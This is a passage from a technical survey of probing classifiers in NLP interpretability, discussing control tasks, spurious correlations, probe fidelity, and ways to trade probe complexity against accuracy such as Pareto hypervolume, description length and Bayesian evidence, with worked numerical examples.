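In both cases, the error is the difference between two divergences, one of which is the divergence on the real labels. Zhu and Rudzicz assume perfect randomisation to show that the remaining terms do not matter. Under this assumption, the random labels are independent of the representation, and the simplified vectors are independent of the real labels.

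The proof covers an idealised pair of controls, because the controls as first proposed do not satisfy its independence assumption. Hewitt and Liang's MLP predicted the random labels with 92.8% accuracy, which would be impossible if the labels were independent of the vectors, and fastText vectors predict parts of speech very well. Independence would also stop the control task from detecting memorisation, because there would be nothing to memorise and every competent probe would do equally badly. When each word has one fixed label, D(random labels) is small for a probe that memorises well and large for one that does not.

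Their experiment is weaker evidence still. Across the more than 10,000 settings in their sweep, the Spearman rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. These correlations are too low to support the abstract's claim that the two criteria "highly agree with each other". The claim is based on their being about as high as the correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single control, which were only 0.06 to 0.18. If the scores followed a joint normal distribution, correlations of 0.09 to 0.16 would mean that selectivity and gain rank two randomly chosen settings in the same order about 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated scores.

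With so many settings, the correlations are probably not zero. Zhu and Rudzicz also observe that both criteria favour a little weight decay, and hidden layers of about 40 to 80 units over both linear and much larger probes. Many settings may have scored almost alike, in which case noise would dominate the rankings and hide agreement about larger differences. The correlations suggest a weak general tendency for the two criteria to favour similar probes, but they don't justify using one criterion in place of the other to choose a probe, even though Belinkov's survey later called the two "almost equivalent, both theoretically and empirically".

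Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that control tasks and random networks gave conflicting results. They compared two ordinary probes on GPT-2 with a method that leaves GPT-2's weights unchanged and learns a prefix, a sequence of 200 artificial tokens that makes the model name the part of speech itself.

| Method | GPT-2, real labels (%) | GPT-2, random labels (%) | Selectivity | Untrained GPT-2, real labels (%) |
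|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 |

On the untrained network, the prefix barely beats always guessing the most common label (12.6%), so it seems to learn almost nothing by itself. Yet it has the worst selectivity of the three. Li and colleagues attributed this conflict to the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. When they ran the control task on the untrained network, the prefix's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 7.7% and the MLP's from 69.6% to 45.7%, so accuracy on a control task also depends on how easily a method can recognise words in the representation. Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing similar probes on one representation. Across layers or networks, a difference in selectivity may come from the representations instead of the probe.

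### The probe relies on a correlated property

A probe that memorises nothing can still track the wrong property. Suppose a model uses one activation, s, for the number of the subject, with positive values for singular. Another activation, n, follows the number of the noun nearest to the verb. The labelled sentences produce four kinds of vector:

| Label | s | n |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | 1 | 1 |
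| Singular | 3 | −1 |
| Plural | −1 | −1 |
| Plural | −3 | 1 |

A linear probe can compute s + kn and predict "singular" when the result is positive. Every value of k between −1 and 3 gives 100% accuracy on these vectors, but only the probe with k = 0 uses s alone, as the model does. A validation set with the same four kinds of vector cannot distinguish that probe from the others.

A max-margin classifier picks whichever of these lines lies farthest from its nearest vector. With k = 0 this distance is 1. With k = 1 it is 2/√2, or about 1.41, for all four vectors, which is the largest distance any line can achieve. The classifier therefore gives the irrelevant activation as much weight as the relevant one. Suppose "the boy with the keys" produces the vector (1, −1.5). The model reads s and correctly encodes "singular", but the probe computes −0.5 and outputs "plural".

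Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved a general version of this result. They assume that the features caused by the property occupy their own activations and predict every label perfectly. They also assume that some other feature predicts the labels of the cases closest to the boundary of a clean probe, which is one that uses only the property's features. A max-margin probe will then give that other feature some weight. Adding a little of this weight to the clean probe moves the closest cases further from the boundary, and the other cases are already far enough away to stay outside the old margin. The clean probe therefore cannot have had the largest margin. The theorem covers max-margin training, but Kumar and colleagues point out that, under mild conditions, a linear classifier trained long enough with a logistic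 loss on separable data approaches the same solution.

Their experiments dropped these assumptions. They trained classifiers that did not use a particular property by holding it constant in the training data. They then applied a method that trains a linear probe for the property, removes the direction it found from the representation, and repeats. Removing an unused property should leave the classifier unaffected, but on a synthetic task its accuracy eventually fell to 50%, which is chance. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, removing information about whether negation words were present also reduced the classifier to chance, except when negation was uncorrelated with the task. On the synthetic task, accuracy fell faster when the unused property was more strongly correlated with the task, as we would expect if the probes had mixed that property with the one the classifier used. This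 is stronger evidence than the eventual collapse, because each removal shrinks the vectors and enough removals would destroy almost any information in them.

The best defence is to break the correlation in the data. For subject number, a researcher can include many sentences in which the nearest noun has the opposite number. Kumar and colleagues suggest comparing the probe's accuracy on such minority cases with that of a second probe, trained with the other property held constant. They define a spuriousness score as |1 − A/A*|, where A is the ordinary probe's accuracy on the minority cases and A* is the second probe's. With accuracies of 45% and 90%, for example, the score is 0.5. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses a simpler check in a study of moral content, where a probe has to beat a classifier given only the weighted word counts by at least 10 percentage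 points. This protects against correlations with vocabulary, but not against others, such as correlations with sentence structure.

Both checks require the researcher to think of the correlated property first. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a problem of identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well. Restricting the probe family can eliminate some candidates, but the paper warns that the choice among the rest then depends on assumptions researchers rarely test. In the example with s and n, all the candidates are linear probes with two weights, so preferring linear probes to MLPs does not rule any of them out.

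### The probe reports the label where the model encodes something else

Suppose a model processes 1,000 sentences and encodes the wrong grammatical number for 50 of them. A probe that always reports the encoded value will disagree with the label on those 50 and score 95%. Another probe predicts the correct label from other cues in the vector, such as traces of the words. It scores 100% but misreports what the model encoded for those 50 sentences. A researcher who selects by validation accuracy will keep the second probe, and the five-point gap will look like strong evidence in its favour.

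We can separate two kinds of disagreement with the model. Let a be the number of sentences that the model encodes wrongly but for which the probe outputs the correct label. Let b be the number that the model encodes correctly but the probe gets wrong. For a property with two values,

correct labels = 950 + a − b

faithful outputs = 1,000 − a − b

| Probe | a | b | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
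| Faithful | 0 | 0 | 95% | 100% |
| Faithful with some noise | 0 | 50 | 90% | 95% |
| Mixed | 30 | 10 | 97% | 96% |
| Infers the label | 50 | 0 | 100% | 95% |

Suppose a model encodes the correct value of a binary property on 95% of examples. If a probe makes fewer errors on those examples, both its accuracy (agreement with the labels) and its fidelity (agreement with the model) rise, so accuracy is a reasonable guide when comparing a poor probe with a decent one. If the probe predicts more of the correct labels on the other 5%, its accuracy rises but its fidelity falls by the same amount. Each point of accuracy above 95% therefore lowers the highest possible fidelity by a point, and a probe with 99% accuracy can have a fidelity of at most 96%. At exactly 95% accuracy, fidelity could be anywhere between 90% and 100%. In practice, the researcher does not know how often the model encodes the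 wrong value, and so cannot tell at what point higher accuracy becomes a bad sign.

More labelled sentences do not help. The faithful probe and the one that infers the label are both always right on the 950 sentences where the label and the encoded value agree. They differ only on the other 50, where the faithful probe is scored as wrong for not matching the label. Control tasks don't solve this either, because a probe could infer the label from a general rule about word endings and still be bad at memorising random labels.

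There is little direct evidence of how often this happens, because nobody can count the 50 sentences in a real model. Giulianelli and colleagues' study of an LSTM suggests that models do store wrong values, and the MLP on BERT's final layer was right about the subject in more sentences than BERT was about the verb. Both findings are a reason to test the probe on sentences where the model gives the wrong answer. If the probe agrees with the labels as often on those sentences as on others, it may be correcting the model's errors. But the model may instead have encoded the right number and failed to use it, so this test is not conclusive by itself.

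Another option is to change the probe's target. *Reasoning Theater* trained its probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer, whether or not it was correct, so a probe could not score better by correcting the model's mistakes. For BERT, a researcher could train the probe on the verb that BERT predicts. That probe might still misreport the grammatical number BERT encodes, because BERT can predict the wrong verb for reasons unrelated to the subject. An experimenter can avoid this ambiguity by planting knowledge in a model, and so deciding what it encodes, but only for the planted facts.

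### The property is present but unused

A probe may also read a property correctly from the vector when the model does not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with natural language inference, in which a network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained networks on about 70,000 pairs from MultiNLI in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks choose an answer. They built similar datasets, one with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects, and trained comparison networks on equally many ordinary pairs.

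An MLP probe then predicted each property from the networks' sentence vectors. For an LSTM encoder that averages its states over the sentence, the results were as follows, with chance at 50%:

| Property | Ordinary training data (%) | Property held constant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The probes did almost equally well on both kinds of network, so we can't tell from their accuracy whether the task needed the property. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained on the full dataset from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for the same encoder. That accuracy was still above chance, and holding tense constant again made little difference.

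The rules used to sort sentences into these datasets matched the existing labels for each property only 88% to 89% of the time, so some sentences with the other value probably got in. A synthetic experiment by Ravichander and colleagues avoids this problem. The network's task was to determine whether two strings begin with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c at a random later position in half of the strings. The c had no bearing on the answer, but probes could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information, but larger probes did not consistently find more of it. The information was in the representation whichever probe they used, so a simpler probe would not have prevented the mistaken conclusion that the network needed it.

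Ravichander and colleagues studied LSTMs and a simpler encoder that sums word vectors, and left transformers to future work. The confusion they describe persists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists, among current failures, taking a linear probe's ability to read a concept as evidence that the network computes it.

In their view, a negative result can mean more than a positive one, because a model cannot use information that its representation lacks. However, a low score does not prove that the information is missing. The more direct test is to remove or change the property inside the model and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Amnesic probing does this by removing the directions that linear probes find and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. But Kumar and colleagues showed that these probes can also pick up correlated features that the task needs. Removing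 those features makes the model worse even if it never used the property, so a badly chosen probe can also make a causal test misleading.

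## How is a probe's simplicity measured and weighed against its accuracy?

Researchers who worry that a probe has learned the task by itself usually look for a simpler probe. They then have to decide how to measure simplicity and how much accuracy to give up for it. Several methods published since 2020 offer procedures for making these decisions, but each requires the researcher to make a choice in advance, and different choices can lead to different probes.

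### What counts as simple

The easiest measure is the number of parameters. It doesn't depend on their values, so a large MLP counts as complex even if training has set nearly all of its weights to zero.

For a linear probe, a researcher can examine the weight matrix W. Its singular values measure how strongly the probe's scores respond to each of a set of perpendicular directions in the representation. The rank of W is the number of singular values that are not zero, so it counts the directions that the probe uses. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, so it also reflects how heavily the probe weights each direction. These two measures can disagree:

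W₁ = [10 0; 0 0]  W₂ = [1 0; 0 1]

Both matrices have four parameters. W₁ has rank 1 and a nuclear norm of 10, while W₂ has rank 2 and a nuclear norm of 2, so W₁ is simpler by rank but W₂ is simpler by norm. The norm also depends on the scale of the representation. If we double every activation and halve W, the probe makes the same predictions with half the norm.

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, also measured a probe's simplicity by how well it can memorise shuffled labels, which works for any architecture. They shuffled the labels across all the words in the training set, trained the probe on them, and recorded its accuracy on that same set. This tests a broader kind of memorising than a control task, where every occurrence of a word has the same label. In another version, they also shuffled the words of the text so that the probe could not rely on regularities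 in real sentences.

Accuracy on shuffled labels depends on what an architecture can learn under given training settings, while the norm of W describes the one probe that training produced. An MLP that could memorise thousands of labels may have learned a nearly linear function from the real ones, in which case the architecture is complex but the trained probe is simple. Pimentel and colleagues ask researchers to state whether they mean the complexity of the architecture or of the trained probe.

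Another way to measure a probe's simplicity is to count the bits needed to describe it to someone who does not have it. Weights pruned during training add almost nothing to the count. But the count depends on which of many possible codes the sender and receiver have agreed to use.

### Drawing a Pareto frontier

Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should not optimise either accuracy or simplicity alone. They plot every candidate by its complexity and its accuracy and discard each probe that another one beats on both. The remaining probes form the Pareto frontier. Suppose four probes have these scores:

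| Probe | Real labels (%) | Shuffled labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 20 |
| Q | 90 | 50 |
| R | 88 | 60 |
| S | 92 | 90 |

R is not on the frontier because Q is both more accurate and less able to memorise. P, Q and S make up the frontier, and the method gives no rule for choosing among them. A researcher can, however, compare the whole frontiers of two representations. If one frontier lies above the other at every level of complexity, that representation's advantage does not depend on how much complexity the researcher is willing to accept.

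When two frontiers cross, Pimentel and colleagues compare the area under each one, which they call the Pareto hypervolume. For P, Q and S the area is 0.69, if complexity runs from 0 to 1 and we count no accuracy below P's complexity. The area is defined only if complexity has an upper limit, which the researcher has to choose for a measure such as the nuclear norm. Suppose probes on representation U reach 85% accuracy at a norm of 10, probes on V reach 90% at a norm of 20, and neither improves at higher norms. U has the larger area if the plot stops at a norm of 100 (76.5 against 72), but V does if it stops at 400 (342 against 331.5). Pimentel and colleagues advise researchers to show the curves along with the area, because the area alone reduces the analysis to a single number.

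Pimentel and colleagues drew frontiers for part-of-speech labels in five languages, and for labels of grammatical relations between pairs of words. For each combination of language, task and representation, they trained 50 linear probes with nuclear-norm penalties of different strengths, and 50 with limits on the rank. When only very simple probes were allowed, the best representation was usually a one-hot encoding, which identifies the word and contains nothing about its context. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText vectors gave higher part-of-speech accuracy than BERT at every value of the nuclear norm. The researchers take this as proof that simplicity alone is a bad criterion, because a simple probe can use little beyond the identity of the word, which is easiest to extract from a one-hot vector.

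The comparison was not quite even, though, because they trained the one-hot vectors along with the probe and kept the other representations fixed. Some of the learning could therefore take place in the vectors, and neither the norm nor the rank of W measures the complexity this adds.

They also trained 50 MLPs for each combination, with up to five hidden layers, and measured each probe's complexity by how well it memorised shuffled labels. On both tasks, the probes that memorised least were about as accurate as those that memorised most, so there was almost no trade-off to study. The tasks may have been too easy. A lookup table built from the training labels, with no neural network, reached 72% to 87% accuracy on parts of speech and 58% to 68% on grammatical relations.

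A clear trade-off appeared when the probe had the harder task of recovering a sentence's grammatical tree by finding the word that each word depends on. In English, BERT had a hypervolume of 0.57 and fastText 0.40. BERT was also ahead in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but slightly behind in Marathi, with 0.25 against 0.27. The choice of task therefore affected the comparison at least as much as the choice of complexity measure.

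### Pruning the model instead of adding a probe

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used the same kind of frontier to argue for a different kind of probe. They searched for a part of BERT that already performs the task, whereas an MLP probe adds new weights that can learn it. Their procedure multiplies each of BERT's weights, or each group of weights, by a mask that can take any value from 0 to 1 during training. Gradient descent adjusts the masks, while a penalty pushes as many as possible to exactly 0. BERT's own weights are either kept at their original values or removed. A small classifier, trained at the same time, takes the pruned network's output as its input.

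One study compared subnetwork probes with MLP probes by measuring the complexity of both in bits. Each mask in a subnetwork probe takes one bit, because it either keeps or removes a group of weights. The number of bits in an MLP weight depends on how precisely the weight must be stated, so the study plotted the MLPs twice, at 1 bit and at 32 bits per weight. Varying the size of the groups took the subnetwork probe from 72 bits, with one mask for each of 72 large weight matrices, to about 42 million bits, with one for each weight. The subnetwork probe was more accurate than an MLP at every complexity tested, even when each MLP weight was counted as only one bit. For parts of speech and grammatical trees, the subnetwork probe remained accurate at 72 bits, while the MLP's accuracy fell sharply at around 20,000 bits.

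The 72-bit figure leaves out the classifier on top, which both methods train. For parts of speech, this classifier has 768 weights per label, so the complete description is much longer than that of the masks alone.

Cao and colleagues also compared the two methods on versions of BERT with random weights, where a good probe should score poorly. They randomized either the layers above the word vectors or the whole network.

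| Task | Method | Trained BERT | Layers reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Grammatical tree | Subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Grammatical tree | MLP | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Named entities | Subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Named entities | MLP | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

According to the abstract, the subnetwork probe scores higher than the MLP on trained models and lower on random ones. The results on trained models support this for all three tasks, but the results on random models clearly support it only for named entities with everything reset. On parts of speech, the subnetwork probe scored higher than the MLP on the random networks too.

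An ordinary probe reads the activations of an unchanged model, but pruning BERT changes its activations, so finding a subnetwork that recovers grammatical trees does not establish that the full network computes them. Choosing masks is also a form of learning. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network trained to classify images learned new tasks through masking alone.

### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

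A uniform price per weight is a crude measure, because some weights need many digits and others hardly matter. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced it with a single number that covers both the accuracy of a probe and the cost of obtaining it. Imagine that two people, Alice and Bob, both have the representations of n sentences, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If Bob already had her trained probe, the cost would be

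−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ)

where yᵢ is the label of sentence i and xᵢ is its representation. This is the cross-entropy summed over all the sentences. But Bob does not have the probe, so the full description length must also include the cost of giving it to him. A probe that has memorised the labels is then no bargain, because sending its weights costs about as much as sending the labels directly.

The variational code sends the weights explicitly. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior α, a probability distribution over the weights. Training then produces a second distribution, β, which is narrow for weights that must have precise values and wide for the others. The total cost is

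L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)]

The KL term is the code length of the probe, and the other term is the expected code length of the labels when Alice and Bob use weights θ drawn from β. A weight whose distribution stays equal to the prior adds nothing to the KL term. Training minimises the sum of the two terms, so it removes parts of the probe that add at least as much code length as they save on the labels.

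The KL term depends on the prior. Suppose the prior for every weight is a normal distribution around zero, and training determines each weight to within a standard deviation of 0.1. Compare a probe that has one weight of 6 with a probe that has four weights of 0.5:

| Standard deviation of the prior | One weight of 6 (bits) | Four weights of 0.5 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 23.7 |

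The probe with four small weights is simpler under the narrow prior, but the probe with one large weight is simpler under the wide prior. Pimentel and colleagues objected to description length in general because, they wrote, a researcher can always "hack" the prior to favour certain probes. They also used shuffled labels for this reason.

The online code never sends the weights. Alice and Bob agree on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed, and divide the labels into S blocks that end at positions t₁, t₂ and so on. Alice sends the first block without a probe, at log₂ K bits per label for K possible labels. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its probabilities to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is

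L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σₛ log₂ p_θₛ(block s + 1 | its representations)

where the sum runs from s = 1 to S − 1 and θₛ are the weights learned from the first s blocks. Suppose Alice sends 1,000 binary labels in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600:

| Labels in block | Labels already sent | Probe A, bits per label | Probe A, total | Probe B, bits per label | Probe B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
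| 100 | 100 | 0.4 | 40 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 600 | 400 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.1 | 60 |
| 1,000 | | | 240 | | 370 |

The two probes have the same loss on the final block, so a researcher cannot choose between them by final loss alone. The online code is 130 bits shorter for A because A learned from fewer labels. Voita and Titov subtract the code length of the labels under a fully trained probe from the length of the online code, and treat the difference as the code length of the probe itself. If both probes still need 0.1 bits per label after training on all 1,000, the labels take up 100 bits, which leaves 140 bits for probe A and 270 for probe B. A probe is "simple" in this sense if it learns from little data, even if it has more parameters.

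The result depends on the block sizes. If Alice sends the same labels in blocks of 200, 200 and 600, she needs 300 bits with A and 380 with B. With blocks of 400 and 600, she needs 460 bits with either probe, because neither is tested before it has 400 labels to learn from. Voita and Titov began with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount each time, so their code lengths reflected early learning.

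### What description length showed on ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with an MLP that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The lengths below are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Labels | Accuracy (%) | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Real | 93.7 | 163 | 173 |
| 0 | Random | 96.3 | 267 | 302 |
| 1 | Real | 97.5 | 85 | 96 |
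| 1 | Random | 91.9 | 470 | 515 |
| 2 | Real | 97.3 | 103 | 115 |
| 2 | Random | 89.4 | 612 | 717 |

On layer 0, which contains word vectors without context, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the random labels took well over 50% more bits to send. The variational method also removed unneeded units from the probe. On layer 1, it kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real labels, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

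They then tried ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of the ten, while the description was shorter for the real labels in all ten. Description length also ranked the layers consistently when they changed the random seed, whereas the ranking by accuracy changed. With one seed, layer 1 scored 97.48% and layer 2 97.31%, and with another they scored 97.38% and 97.48%.

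Voita and Titov conclude from these results that description length makes a search for probe settings unnecessary. Their evidence is good for the comparison they tested most directly, between real and random labels, because we know which answer is right there. The evidence is weaker for choosing a probe. The ranking of layers was stable across ten settings, so the choice of probe matters less for ranking layers, but this stability doesn't show which of the ten probes best describes what ELMo encodes.

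The two codes mostly agreed, but small differences in description length can depend on the code. Voita and Titov report that layer 2 was worse than layer 1 on all seven tasks with another version of ELMo. This holds for the variational code, but the online code was slightly shorter for layer 2 on two of the tasks, named entities and semantic relations. When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code on layer 2 was longer for the trained network than for one with random weights (56,800 bits against 54,300), but the online code was shorter for the trained network (55,000 against 65,000).

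The online code is still in use. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) applied it in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* to methods that highlight the words responsible for a language model's answer. They trained a probe on the highlight scores to predict whether the model had answered from a supplied passage or from memory, and sent the labels one at a time. They also report mutual information, but added description length because mutual information doesn't penalize complexity and is prone to overfitting.

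### When the ranking depends on the size of the dataset

In *Evaluating Representations by the Complexity of Learning Low-Loss Predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) objected that description length can rank the same candidates differently depending on how many labels are available. They were comparing representations, but the objection applies equally to probes. Suppose that after 1,000 labels A stays at 0.1 bits per label, while B improves to 0.05. B's code is 130 bits longer at that point, but the gap shrinks by 0.05 bits with every further label, so B catches up after another 2,600. A therefore has the shorter code with 2,000 labels in total (340 bits against B's 420), but B has the shorter code with 5,000 (570 bits against A's 640).

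Validation loss has the same problem, since it depends on how much training data the probe had. Whitney and colleagues relate both measures to one curve, L(n), the expected loss of a probe trained on n labels. Validation loss is the height of the curve at one value of n, and the online code is approximately the area under the curve up to that value. They propose fixing a target loss ε instead of a dataset size. One of their measures is the number of labels needed to reach ε. The other, surplus description length, adds up only the loss above the target:

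SDL(ε) = Σₙ max(0, L(n) − ε)

With ε = 0.1, the surplus is 140 bits for A and 270 for B. With ε = 0.05, it is 320 bits for B and infinite for A, because A never reaches the target. The result no longer depends on the size of the dataset, provided there are enough labels to reach the target, but the researcher now has to choose ε, and in this example that choice decides the ranking.

### Choosing a probe by its Bayesian evidence

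Researchers usually need a validation set because a flexible probe can always fit its training labels at least as well as a more restricted version of itself. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, avoid this by averaging over all the weights that a probe might have, instead of using only the best ones. A probe specification P consists of an architecture and a prior over its weights. Its evidence, also known as the marginal likelihood, is the probability that it gives to the observed labels before training:

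p(y|x, P) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|P) dθ

Two tiny probes that ignore the representation show how this penalises flexibility. Probe F always gives "singular" a probability of 0.5. Probe G makes that probability adjustable, and its prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Any sequence of ten labels has a probability of 1/1,024 under F. Under G, a sequence with k singular labels has a probability of k!(10 − k)!/11!, averaged over all of G's settings.

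If six of the ten labels are singular, G's evidence is 1/2,310, so F is the better choice. If nine are singular, G's evidence is 1/110, and G is better. Comparing the probes by their best fit would never favour F. Even with six singular labels, setting G to 0.6 after seeing the labels gives the sequence a probability of 1/837. G's evidence is lower than this because most of its possible settings predict these labels badly.

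The connection with a validation set becomes clear if we write the evidence as a product:

p(y|x, P) = p(y₁|x, P) × p(y₂|y₁, x, P) × p(y₃|y₁, y₂, x, P) × …

Each factor is a prediction of one label from the labels before it, so every label is used for testing before it is used for training. Taking −log₂ of both sides gives an online code with blocks of one label, in which Alice and Bob average over all possible weights instead of training a single probe. Unlike the length of an ordinary online code, the length of this code doesn't depend on the order of the labels.

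For neural networks, nobody can calculate the integral exactly. Immer and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which treats the region around the trained weights θ* as a bell curve:

log p(y|x, P) ≈ log p(y|x, θ*) + log p(θ*|P) − ½ log det(H/2π)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss (including the prior term) at θ*. The first term measures how well the probe fits. The other two lower the score when the weights are improbable under the prior, or when the labels restrict many of them to a narrow range. Weight decay corresponds to the width of the prior, so the method can use the same formula to set it, adjusting it repeatedly during training to raise the approximate evidence. It does this for a linear probe and for MLPs with one and two hidden layers, then keeps whichever scores highest. It uses held-out test data only to check the results.

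Weakening the weight decay of a linear probe on BERT for two German tasks widened the gap between its training and test loss. It also lowered the evidence, which is calculated from the training labels alone. This suggests that the evidence can reveal overfitting, and it confirms that linear probes can overfit. When every parameter had its own weight decay, a large group of weights shrank almost to zero in the best linear probes for English parts of speech.

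The probe with the highest evidence varied across 28 tasks. For properties of words and pairs of words, it usually had at least one hidden layer, except on random vectors. For two tasks about whole passages, it was always linear, but every representation had evidence close to that of random vectors. The probes on these tasks had probably learned little more than to guess the most common label, and a linear probe is the simplest way to do that.

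Immer and colleagues contrast their method with Pareto hypervolume, which depends on a complexity measure. But their method depends on the prior in the same way, so the two weight priors in the earlier example would give different evidence for the same architecture. Choosing the prior's width by its evidence removes some of this freedom, but the researcher still chooses a normal distribution for the prior, which architectures to compare, and how to approximate the integral.

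### Fixing the family instead

Another approach is to state openly which kind of probe the result refers to. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family V of allowed predictors. Let H_V(T|R) be the lowest expected cross-entropy that any member of V achieves when it reads the representation R. Let H_V(T|∅) be the lowest that any member achieves without it. The usable information is

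I_V(R → T) = H_V(T|∅) − H_V(T|R)

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, it can be much less. In the earlier example, the signs of activations a and b match only when the subject is singular. If all four combinations of signs are equally common, the vector contains 1 bit of usable information for MLPs but 0 bits for linear probes, which can do no better than assign a probability of 0.5 to both singular and plural.

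Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase from one layer to the next. If the next layer computes the product of a and b, a linear probe can read the subject's number from it, so the linear usable information rises from 0 bits to 1. The definition therefore gives "easier to extract" a precise meaning for a linear classifier, and it makes comparisons between layers meaningful when they use one fixed type of probe.

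Usable information cannot be used to choose the probe family. A larger family contains every predictor in the smaller one, so its lowest cross-entropy is never higher. As long as both families can output the overall label frequencies, the larger one has at least as much usable information. Picking the family with the most usable information therefore leads towards the largest family available, and the researcher ends up estimating mutual information again. Simplicity enters only through the researcher's decision to exclude some predictors. Even limiting the norm of a linear probe defines a new family with its own amount of usable information.

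The definition also does not account for how hard a probe is to train. If the lowest loss that A's and B's families can each reach on balanced labels is 0.1 bits, both have 0.9 bits of usable information, even though B needed far more labels to get near that loss.

### Taking the simplest probe within a tolerance

In practice, the best score often belongs to a large probe that beats a much smaller one by very little. A common response is to accept any probe that is nearly as good as the best, then keep the simplest. Breiman, Friedman and colleagues introduced a version of this in 1984 for pruning decision trees, which statisticians call the one-standard-error rule. For probes, it works as follows:

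1. Divide the labelled sentences into, for example, five parts. Train each candidate on four parts and measure its loss on the remaining one, leaving out each part in turn.
2. Calculate each candidate's average loss, and the standard error of that average from the variation between the five results.
3. Find the candidate with the lowest average loss and add its standard error to that loss.
4. Keep the simplest candidate whose average loss does not exceed this sum.

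Suppose the candidates, ordered from simplest to most complex, have these losses:

| Probe | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| Linear, rank 2 | 0.310 |
| Linear, full rank | 0.212 |
| MLP, 50 hidden units | 0.205 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 0.200 |

If the standard error of the best probe is 0.015, the limit is 0.215 and the rule selects the full-rank linear probe. With a hundred times as many sentences, the standard error would shrink to about 0.0015. If the losses stayed the same, the limit would be 0.2015 and the rule would select the largest MLP. Because the tolerance shrinks as the sample grows, the rule stops favouring simple probes once there is plenty of data.

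Bayesian evidence behaves in a similar way. The largest MLP encodes each label in 0.012 fewer bits than the full-rank linear probe, a difference of 12 bits over 1,000 labels and 12,000 over a million. The penalty for its additional weights grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels. Choi, Spencer and Miller (2026), in *Robust model selection using likelihood as data*, demonstrate the effect with mixtures of bell curves fitted to the velocities of 4,215 galaxies. As they increased the sample from 40 galaxies to 4,000, a Bayesian posterior and two standard criteria (AIC and BIC) all favoured more and more components. None of the three measured how much closer to the truth the extra components brought the model.

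Choi and colleagues separate the tolerance from the sampling error. Their paper is about statistical models in general, but the rule carries over easily to probes. Let μₖ be the expected loss of probe k, and let c(k) be its complexity on a scale that the researcher supplies. For a tolerance δ, probe k is good enough if

μₖ ≤ minⱼ μⱼ + δ

The rule finds the lowest complexity among the probes that are good enough, then selects the probe with the smallest loss at that complexity. For probes, μₖ is the expected cross-entropy. It includes the unknown H(T|R), which cancels when candidates are compared because it is the same for all of them.

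The expected losses are unknown, so Choi and colleagues estimate them from a table of every model's loss on every observation. They also estimate the correlations between models, because two probes tend to have high losses on the same sentences. As a result, each probe's average loss might have a standard error of 0.015 while the difference between two averages has one of only 0.003. The linear probe's disadvantage of 0.012 bits would then be four standard errors and almost certainly real, even though it counts as negligible under the one-standard-error rule. Whether it is too small to matter depends on δ. The method uses the estimated losses and correlations to calculate the probability that each level of complexity is the lowest one within the tolerance.

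Since a tolerance in bits is hard to interpret, they express it as a share of what there is to explain:

τ = δ / (μ_noise − μ_min)

Here μ_min is the lowest loss among the candidates, and μ_noise is the loss of a deliberately uninformative model. For balanced binary labels, this could be a probe that always answers 0.5, with a loss of 1 bit. The best probe in the example then explains 0.8 bits, and each value of τ gives a limit:

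| τ | Highest acceptable loss (bits) | Probe selected |
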